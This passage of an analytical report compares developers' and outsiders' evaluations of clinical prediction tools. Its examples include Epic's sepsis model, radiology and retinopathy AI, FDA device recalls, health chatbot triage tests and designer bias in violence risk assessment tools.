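Among ordinary patients, Epic's readmission model performed about as well as Epic had reported, scoring 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 at three general hospitals around Duke University. The lowest result, 0.51, came from 467 people receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital, and others came from cancer patients and from a hospital in Switzerland. Patel and colleagues say that Epic's confidence interval for this model doesn't overlap with theirs, but the published intervals meet at 0.73.

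The end-of-life gap is harder to dismiss. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, the group Epic had warned about, and one of those tested the index on deaths within six months instead of a year. The third covered people aged 65 or over and found 0.82. Excluding younger adults makes it harder to rank patients by risk, because age strongly predicts death. That could explain some of the difference from Epic's 0.89, but nobody has published a test of the index on a population like Epic's.

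Only two outside studies have tested the no-show model. It scored 0.58 in the Texas test and 0.65 in the other, which studied people with HIV. Both scores are so far below Epic's 0.77 that the choice of patients probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The sepsis average counts many Michigan hospital stays twice, because Kamran and colleagues' data include the period that Wong, Otles and colleagues had already covered. This hardly changes the average, because the nine hospitals in Lyons's network alone average 0.65. The average leaves out the favourable result from Cull and colleagues. It also leaves out Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, reports a test in two county emergency departments that later researchers cite among the poor results.

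Patel and colleagues estimate that, for each of the five models with an average, at least 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between sites and studies, not chance. Even the deterioration index, whose average almost matches Epic's figure, scored 0.72 at one hospital and 0.85 at another in the same Connecticut group. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before turning on its alerts.

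### Version 2

Epic told *Becker's Hospital Review* (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, about four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic released version 2 in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on internal company documents, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new definition is Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of both infection and organ damage. Epic also replaced the logistic regression with a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees.

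*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, a figure the paper attributes to a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company. In the test, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems.

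| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one score per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alerts that were correct, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC, every score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

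The researchers had no obvious reason to favor Epic. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had worked on the critical 2021 study, and Patrick Lyons had led the study of nine hospitals. The second row of the table is the most relevant to the earlier complaint about leakage. When the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

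Dutta and colleagues reached a similar result at Mass General Brigham, a large system in Massachusetts, where version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. They conclude that its performance didn't fall significantly when they counted only predictions made before treatment. Their results don't fully support this, because the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. They also scored the same predictions under two other official definitions of sepsis and got 0.85 and 0.94. The choice of definition therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.09, which is more than the width of Epic's reported range.

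One weakness of the four-system study is that version 2 was already sending alerts while the researchers tested it. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify cases, so the alerts could have caused more of the model's predictions to be counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and the AUROC they measured was just as high.

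### How much better version 2 is

The model improved less at Michigan than the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82 in 2026 suggests. The 2021 study covered only admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk. This group made up 68% of the patients at Mass General Brigham, where version 2 scored 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department.

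A fairer comparison uses the same patients for both versions. Wong, Currey and colleagues left version 1 running in the background, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the four systems. Version 2 scored higher at all four. But version 1's best result was above the range Epic had originally reported for it, which is another sign of how much the results depend on the patients and the definition.

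Most of version 2's alerts are still false alarms. With each system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic disclosed this in its own documentation, which gave a range of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity.

The sensitivity figure leaves out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, that removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so if the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total. At Emory, where the exclusion removed 9.8%, it would catch 54%. The exclusion is reasonable, since nobody expects a forecast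 for someone who arrives already ill, but it means the 60% figure doesn't apply to everyone who comes in with sepsis.

Giving each patient a single score also makes the model look more accurate than it does to the staff who receive its alerts. The usual method takes the patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. But a nurse sees a new score every 15 minutes and has to decide each time whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Only 2% to 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within that time. Many of the high scores are repeated warnings about the same patient, so a hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the alarm for eight hours after it sounds, but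 the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a much larger drop at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour. The number of false alarms per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early alarm often silenced a later one closer to the onset of sepsis.

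Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes models look better than they are because patients without sepsis tend to leave quickly and so have few chances to trigger a false alarm. In their data, the median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it. In Kamran and colleagues' study of admitted patients, long stays without sepsis probably had the opposite effect. Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour method is also stricter than the one in the four-system study. It starts two hours after admission and compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model's score isn't raised by the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival.

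All four hospital systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues had tuned version 2 to their own past patients, and Mass General Brigham had trained it on about 250,000 local encounters. Epic designed the model, but much of what it learned came from the hospitals' data, so the hospitals were partly testing their own work. Tuning also removes one of the main reasons a model does worse in a new place. But tuning can't fully explain version 2's performance, because Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version and still got 0.86 by the usual method, the top of the range that Epic gave to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

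### Motive or method

Method is a better explanation than commercial interest for most of the gap in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic ran its own tests of both versions and had much the same commercial interest in each, so if that interest were enough to inflate a figure, version 2's should have been inflated as well. The method changed between versions, above all the definition of sepsis, and outsiders using diagnosis codes found 0.83. Outsiders also reproduced Epic's figures for deterioration and intensive-care deaths to within 0.01, and a company that exaggerated whenever it could is unlikely to have reported figures that accurate.

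Epic's interests may still have contributed to the problem, because scrutiny increased at the same time as the method changed. Epic knew when it released version 2 that hospitals would test it and publish the results, and it may have been more careful for that reason. This is possible even though Epic says it started work before the Michigan study appeared, because Tuttle and colleagues cite an outside test of version 1 from as early as February 2019.

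A conflict of interest can also affect which methods a developer thinks to question. Billing codes were convenient, so Epic didn't need a bad motive to use them. But they produced a good score, and a developer with a good score has little reason to ask whether its model's predictions merely reflect what doctors already suspect. Kamran and colleagues answered that question with records that any hospital using the model would have. There is no public evidence of whether Epic asked it before the release.

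Epic's customers could test the model themselves because they had both its scores and their patients' outcomes, and they were free to publish what they found. Even so, the critical Michigan study did not appear until three years after the release of version 1, and Epic replaced the model the following year. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

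## Diagnostic AI tested on patients from other hospitals

Epic's sepsis model is only one product, so it can't show how often developers' figures are accurate for other hospitals. Researchers have tested many more systems that diagnose disease from medical images, and these are usually less accurate on patients from other hospitals. But developers run many of those tests themselves, so the drop may be due to the different patients and provide little evidence about how the choice of evaluator affects results.

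### How far accuracy falls

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of deep learning systems that read scans. For each of the 86 algorithms, they compared the internal validation score with the external one. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the outside data and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review. "Substantially" meant a drop of at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

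The outside datasets were usually smaller, so some of the individual drops are probably due to chance. But chance would raise scores about as often as it lowered them, so it can't explain why four in five fell. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about the algorithms that did better on outside data, because those data may have overlapped with the training data or included unusually easy cases. The review could understate the problem if researchers whose models failed elsewhere didn't publish those results.

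Other reviews cover narrower topics and find less of a pattern. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI that detects age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, in photographs of the retina. Average sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94% in the nine studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in the five without it. The two groups of studies tested different systems, so these averages don't show whether the systems performed worse on new patients. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) found an average AUROC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones, but these averages also come from different sets of studies. Yu and colleagues compared each algorithm's internal and external results, which is a better way to measure the drop.

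Many developers never test on outside data. Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, found 84 studies with models that predict which sepsis patients will die, and only 18 of them tested a model on outside data. Internal scores went as high as 0.99, while the average on outside data was 0.79. That average is probably a little high, because when researchers tested several models and didn't say which was their main one, the reviewers used the one that scored best.

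### New patients, same judge

The people who built the sepsis models also ran nearly all of the tests on patients from other hospitals. Lei and colleagues sort the 84 studies in their review by what each one did, and every category includes building a model. The review can't show whether developers favour their own models, because it has almost no results from outsiders to compare with theirs.

A test described as "independent" can still be run by the system's developer. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, looked for independent tests of AI for breast cancer screening. Of the 25 studies they examined most closely, they accepted 13 and rejected 12 that had only internal validation. They applied "independent" to the patients, not the testers, so the 13 include McKinney and colleagues' test of a Google system,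 which Google researchers led. Two of the reviewers had co-written one of the studies under review, which they disclosed.

To tell whether a model's score changed because of the evaluator or the patients, a test has to change one and keep the other the same. An outsider can rerun a developer's model on the developer's test patients, so that any difference in the score comes from the evaluator's choices. Or the developer and an outsider can each test the model on the same new patients. Both designs are rare, partly because companies keep their data private. In 12 of the 13 mammography studies, the developers had trained and internally tested the AI on at least some private data.

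Reviewers can also compare studies with and without vendor involvement. In the macular degeneration review, the vendor was involved in six of the 14 studies. Average specificity was 96% in those six and 88% in the other eight, so the AI raised false alarms about a third as often when the vendor was involved. Sensitivity was also higher, at 93% against 89%. This pattern is only weak evidence of favourable bias. Chance would produce a gap in specificity at least that large about 7% of the time, and the review made 22 such comparisons, so one or two results like this are unsurprising. Vendors may also have had better systems than the academic teams.

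### Seven products tested on the same images

In a stronger design, an outside body collects the patients' data, withholds it from the companies, and runs several companies' products on it. This means the same evaluator tests every product on the same patients, using the same definition of disease.

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Aaron Lee of the University of Washington and his colleagues tested seven algorithms that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The algorithms came from five companies, and the team ran them on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans. Human graders had already assessed the photographs as part of the veterans' care. Experts also regraded a random sample of 7,379 images without knowing the earlier grades, the team explained in Retina Today.

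Ophthalmology 360's *Variations in specificity, safety amongst AI algorithms for diabetic retinopathy screening* gives these ranges from the team's conference presentation:

| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 51.0% | 85.9% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 83.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Patients with the most advanced disease whom the algorithm failed to refer | 0.9% | 33.6% |

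The most sensitive algorithm missed 14 of every 100 patients who needed to see an eye doctor, and the least sensitive missed 49. HealthDay (2021) reported that most of the algorithms did no better than the human graders on the regraded images, though two had higher sensitivity.

The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* concludes that the algorithms don't perform as well as their makers claim. Some of the shortfall may come from poor-quality photographs, which the researchers included but a company might leave out of its own test. But every product read the same photographs, so poor quality alone can't explain why one found 86% of cases and another 51%. The thresholds the companies chose probably explain part of the difference, because a product can find more cases by accepting more false alarms. The test patients were American veterans, who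 may also resemble some companies' training patients more than others', since the five companies came from the United States, China, Portugal and France.

A hospital can use results like these to choose a product without trusting any company's own figures. The results don't measure how much each company had overstated its accuracy, because that would require the accuracy the company claimed for similar patients. Companies also chose whether to take part, and a company that doubted its product had a reason not to.

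The organiser of a comparison can have interests of its own. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of 156 patients taken with a handheld camera made by Optomed, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. Optomed stood to gain if AI worked well with its camera, whichever algorithm performed best.

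### A claim that held up

Favourable early results sometimes hold up under much harder testing. Anderson and colleagues found five studies in which radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, and in all five the AI improved their accuracy, raising AUROC by 0.03 to 0.12. Those studies used small sets of old mammograms with far more cancers than a real screening programme would see. This kind of evidence is still the norm. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, 12 of which used old records.

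A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

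Researchers led by a team at Lund University ran the trial, and the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical supplied its commercial software, Transpara. Random assignment made the two groups of women comparable, so neither the company nor the researchers could improve the result by picking easier patients. The researchers also counted cancers found after a clear screening, which a test based only on the radiologists' findings would miss. The result applies to radiologists using one product in one country, not to AI working alone.

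### Evidence behind devices on the American market

Few products have evidence of this quality. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, three were tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The existing product may have taken the same route, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a device with little clinical testing.

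Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at whether public documents for 903 devices reported a study of clinical performance, and whether a recall followed:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

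The recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for devices with one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link among 950 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance.

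Differences between the devices may explain much of this link. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 12% for products that combine software with hardware and 2% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost entirely. However, their statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so the true difference could be larger.

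Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy, because a product that misses disease may never be recalled if nobody notices. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

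Neither recall study recorded who ran the clinical validation. A device could count as validated because its manufacturer had tested it, so the studies can't show whether independent testing would have prevented recalls. Outsiders often can't judge the manufacturers' tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had public details of the study's design.

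### Health chatbots

OpenAI measures ChatGPT's medical ability largely with its own tests. More than 260 doctors helped it create HealthBench, Healthcare Dive reports. The benchmark consists of realistic health conversations and doctor-written criteria for scoring the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison with doctors, who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, more highly than the doctors' answers. OpenAI designed the comparison and decided what to publish.

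Outsiders got a much less favourable result when they tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version. In 33 of 64 emergency cases (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

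The 52% figure comes from only four descriptions of an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses about stroke and three other textbook emergencies. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports OpenAI's objection that people use the product in a conversation with follow-up questions, not through a single prompt.

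The format of the test mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave six other models the same four descriptions, without the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they work. In the free-text version, two AI models converted each answer into one of the four levels.

| Form of question and answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
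|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's own style, answered in free text | 50% |
| The same message, answered with a letter | 21% |

All the free-text answers counted as errors were in the 24-to-48-hour category. Most told the patient to be seen that day and explained what would be a reason to go to the emergency department sooner. The original researchers held that the asthma patient had to go there at once, but a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed. An outsider's choice of outcome can therefore make a product look worse than it is, just as a developer's choice can make it look better.

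Ramaswamy and colleagues found another failure that the format of the answers is less likely to explain. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when a patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message included normal laboratory results.

Outside tests of newer models have found fewer missed emergencies, although the cases differ too much for a direct comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 4 out of 50 high-risk cases, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8, and xAI's Grok 4.1 underrated 11. The confidence that models report is little help in spotting such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*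 (2026) recorded 23 underrated emergencies, and the chatbots had reported high confidence in every one.

A chatbot that answers well may still not help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Many of the chatbot users left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. The researchers disclosed no stake in the models and still measured 95% when they tested the models alone, so having an outsider run that test instead of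 the developer wouldn't have lowered the figure.

### One clinical tool, two studies

Two studies in Kenya tested nearly the same tool in the same chain of clinics, Penda Health. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits, and nearly all of its researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated the records, the reductions were 19% and 22%. The researchers used the doctors' lower figures as their main result.

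*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients, sponsored by PATH, a global health organisation. None of the authors came from OpenAI, but three Penda authors from the first study also took part. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was also compatible with no effect. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

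The two studies' findings mostly agree, although their headlines seem to conflict. The doctors who reviewed records for the trial also rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. In the study with OpenAI, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, which wasn't a significant difference either. Whether a study counted errors in the records or followed what happened to patients affected its conclusion more than which research team ran it.

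## Studies by a tool's designers compared with studies by outsiders

The two Kenyan studies differed in more than their research teams. Such differences are more likely to average out when designers and outsiders have each tested the same tools many times. The clearest comparison of this kind involves tools that psychiatrists, prisons and courts use to predict whether a person will commit an offence, violent or otherwise.

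Few of these tools are AI. With an actuarial tool, an assessor scores a person on a fixed list of factors, and a formula turns the total into a probability. A structured judgement tool has a similar list, but the assessor relies on clinical experience to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. The designers can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony, and their careers benefit if the tool predicts well.

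### The authorship effect

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) reviewed 83 studies of nine widely used tools for assessing violence risk. The studies covered 104 samples and 30,165 people, 31% of whom offended during an average follow-up of four and a half years. The diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in studies published by a tool's designers and 3.08 in studies published by outsiders, a difference called the authorship effect.

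The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool, which flags both groups equally often, has a ratio of 1. Suppose a tool flags 70 of 100 people who later offend and 43 of 100 people who don't. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, for the first group and 43 to 57, or 0.75, for the second. Dividing 2.33 by 0.75 gives about 3.1, close to the figure from the independent studies.

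A tool with a ratio of 6.22 that caught the same 70 offenders would wrongly flag 27 of the other 100 people, compared with 43 at a ratio of 3.08. In a population where 31% offend, 54% of the people flagged at the higher ratio would go on to offend, compared with 42% at the lower ratio.

Turning these ratios into AUROCs requires an assumption about the scores. If the scores of offenders and non-offenders both follow logistic curves (bell-shaped, with slightly thick tails) of equal spread, a tool has the same diagnostic odds ratio D at every threshold, and

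AUROC = D × (D − 1 − ln D) / (D − 1)²

This gives about 0.77 for the designers' studies and 0.68 for the independent ones. Normal curves give 0.76 and 0.67, so the gap is about 0.09 either way. These figures are only an illustration, because real scores may not follow either curve.

In 25 of the 83 studies, at least one author had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 contained a statement disclosing this, so readers had little chance to allow for the conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals involved asked authors for such disclosures, and some authors may have made one that the journal didn't print.

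### Only twelve designers' samples

The figure for designers comes from only 12 samples, compared with 92 from outsiders. Ten of the 104 samples lacked the data needed for the main comparison, and the published statistics imply that one of those ten was a designer's. In Singh and colleagues' regression, the designers' ratio was about 2.3 times the outsiders', but the standard error gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 4.7. At the bottom of that range, the gap in AUROC would be only about 0.02.

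Designers and outsiders also tested different mixes of tools. Outsiders contributed 37 samples on three tools that no designer's study covered. Three of the 12 designers' samples tested a tool for predicting spousal assault, which only one independent sample tested. No tool had more than three designers' studies, so Singh and colleagues couldn't compare the two groups tool by tool. They did compare them within broader categories:

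| Studies compared | Designers' ratio | Outsiders' ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| Actuarial tools | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Structured judgement tools | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers | 8.73 | 3.07 | 0.34 |
| All, counting translators as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if authorship made no difference. Designers tested more judgement tools, which scored higher no matter who ran the study, but this explains little of the overall gap because designers also reported higher ratios within each type of tool.

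Singh and colleagues conclude that the authorship effect is specific to journal articles, but their data don't support this. Designers had only two samples outside journals, both from conferences, and their ratio was even higher in those than in journals. The paper gives a regression coefficient of −1.03 for this comparison, which would mean that designers reported worse results than outsiders. The two groups' ratios imply about +1.04, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Outsiders' published and unpublished studies produced almost the same ratio, so there is no sign that journals' preference for good results raised the outsiders' ratio.

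Adding translators' 17 samples to the designers' reduced the ratio from 6.22 to 4.45, which suggests that translators' results were closer to those of outsiders. This is hard to explain, because translators usually know the tool well and often have a stake in its success in their own country, so both skill and bias should raise their results.

The effect also depends on the cutoff between high and low risk. In the main analysis, Singh and colleagues counted people rated moderate or high as flagged. When they counted only those rated high, the designers' ratio was about 1.4 times the outsiders', a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). They report this result in the paper but not in the abstract. Adjusting the main analysis for type of offence, ethnic mix and average age made the estimated effect slightly larger but less certain (p = 0.08).

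Taken together, the data make an authorship effect likely in this field, but "twice as accurate" is too precise a summary of 12 samples.

### Bias or better use of the tool

Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini found that scores on three actuarial tools correlated with later offending at 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in other studies. As with methods for analysing genetic data, designers' skill could explain part of this gap. In a commentary on the study, *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) suggest that designers may score people more accurately, plan better studies and take more care that assessors follow the rules. They therefore propose the neutral term "investigator effect".

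Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped to design two of those three tools, disputed the finding in 2010. Singh and colleagues report that Harris's team re-analysed the studies of their own tools, added unpublished work, removed overlapping samples and found similar AUROCs whether designers or outsiders had run the study. A Master's thesis by Guy, supervised by designers of structured judgement tools, also found no gap.

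Singh and colleagues reply that Harris and his co-authors reported no statistical test, and that Guy relied on confidence intervals overlapping, which can happen even when a difference is statistically significant. Both criticisms are fair, but neither shows that a gap existed. Their objection to the AUROC as a measure is less convincing, since Fazel's later reviews of such tools rely on it. The people who found no gap had their own stake in that answer, or supervisors who did. But removing duplicate samples and adding unpublished ones improved on the 2008 study, and no later analysis has had enough designers' studies to settle the matter for those two tools.

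Lilienfeld and Jones suggest that if designers do better because they are more skilled at interviewing and scoring, the gap between designers and outsiders should be larger for tools that leave more to the assessor's judgement. If it isn't, the cause is more likely to be how designers analyse and report their data. In the 2013 data, designers' ratios were 2.1 times those of outsiders for actuarial tools and 1.7 times for judgement tools, which is weak evidence against the skill explanation. Singh and colleagues interpret the same pattern in the opposite way, arguing that actuarial tools have stricter rules and so lose more accuracy when outsiders depart from them. There are only six designers' samples for each type of tool, too few to establish which interpretation is right.

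Studies with better-trained assessors or closer agreement between assessors didn't report higher accuracy, which also counts against skill as an explanation. However, researchers reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples.

A prison choosing a tool has less reason than a researcher to care whether the gap between designers' and outsiders' results comes from skill or from favourable reporting. If the prison's staff will use the tool less carefully than its designers did, the designers' figure is too high for that prison, even if they measured it honestly. But the remedy depends on the cause, because better training could close a gap caused by skill but not one caused by favourable reporting.

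It can be hard to tell why studies of the same tool disagree, as with the Swiss tool FOTRES. Authorities in German-speaking Switzerland must use it to assess high-risk offenders. Räz (2022), in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, found no independent study of how well it predicts reoffending. Two studies tested whether different assessors give the same person similar scores. One, which Räz doesn't count as independent, described the agreement as "excellent", while a small independent study found it low or medium. The assessors in the independent study may have been less practised, or the other team may have judged its own results too kindly.

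Putting rivals on the same team would work against either cause. Lilienfeld and Jones cite research on psychotherapy in which studies tended to report smaller benefits when the first and second authors favoured different treatments. They recommend that such teams agree in advance on what would count as success or failure, though they admit that it can be hard to get rival camps in their field to talk to each other.

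### Medical prediction models

In medicine, who tests a model seems to make a much smaller difference. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) followed 127 newly published models. Later studies tested only 32 of them on outside data, and 22 of those were tested by people with no part in the original work. The median AUROC fell by 0.04 when the testers included some of the model's authors and by 0.05 when they included none. Most of the fall therefore occurred even when testers had a stake in the model. The two medians come from different sets of tests, so the 0.01 difference is only a rough guide to how much the testers' involvement matters.

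*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) used far more data, from 2,030 external tests of models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. It measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained on new patients. For example, a model that falls from 0.77 to 0.73 has lost 0.04 of its original 0.27 advantage, or 15%. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did when their own authors tested them than when outsiders did, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

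| Who ran the external test | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's authors, in the article that introduced it | 9.8 (5.4 to 14.2) | 5.5 (−0.8 to 11.9) |
| At least one of its authors, in a later article | 7.3 (−1.2 to 15.8) | 5.1 (−4.2 to 14.4) |

The adjustment allowed for how closely the new patients resembled the original ones and for differences in data and methods. For a model with an original AUROC of 0.77, the adjusted differences are about 0.015, and both could be due to chance. Testing on patients who resembled the original ones only distantly, rather than closely, reduced the AUROC by about 0.026 after the same adjustment. The choice of patients therefore seems to matter more than the choice of tester.

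These gaps are much smaller than the illustrative 0.09 for violence tools. A formula that uses hospital records depends less on a designer's skill, which may explain some of the difference. The estimate for violence tools is also so uncertain that their true gap could be nearly as small.

This comparison is impossible for many AI models because no outsiders have published tests of them. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* reviewed 486 models and found no independent external validation of any of them. When a model had been tested on outside data, its developers had run the test and reported it in the same article that presented the model.

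### Studies paid for by manufacturers

Research on drugs and medical devices offers much more data on financial interests, though it compares studies by who funded them, not by who wrote them. A manufacturer may run a trial itself or pay others to run it, so sponsored trials include both first-party and second-party evaluations. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others. Medicine treats Cochrane reviews as a standard for summarising evidence.

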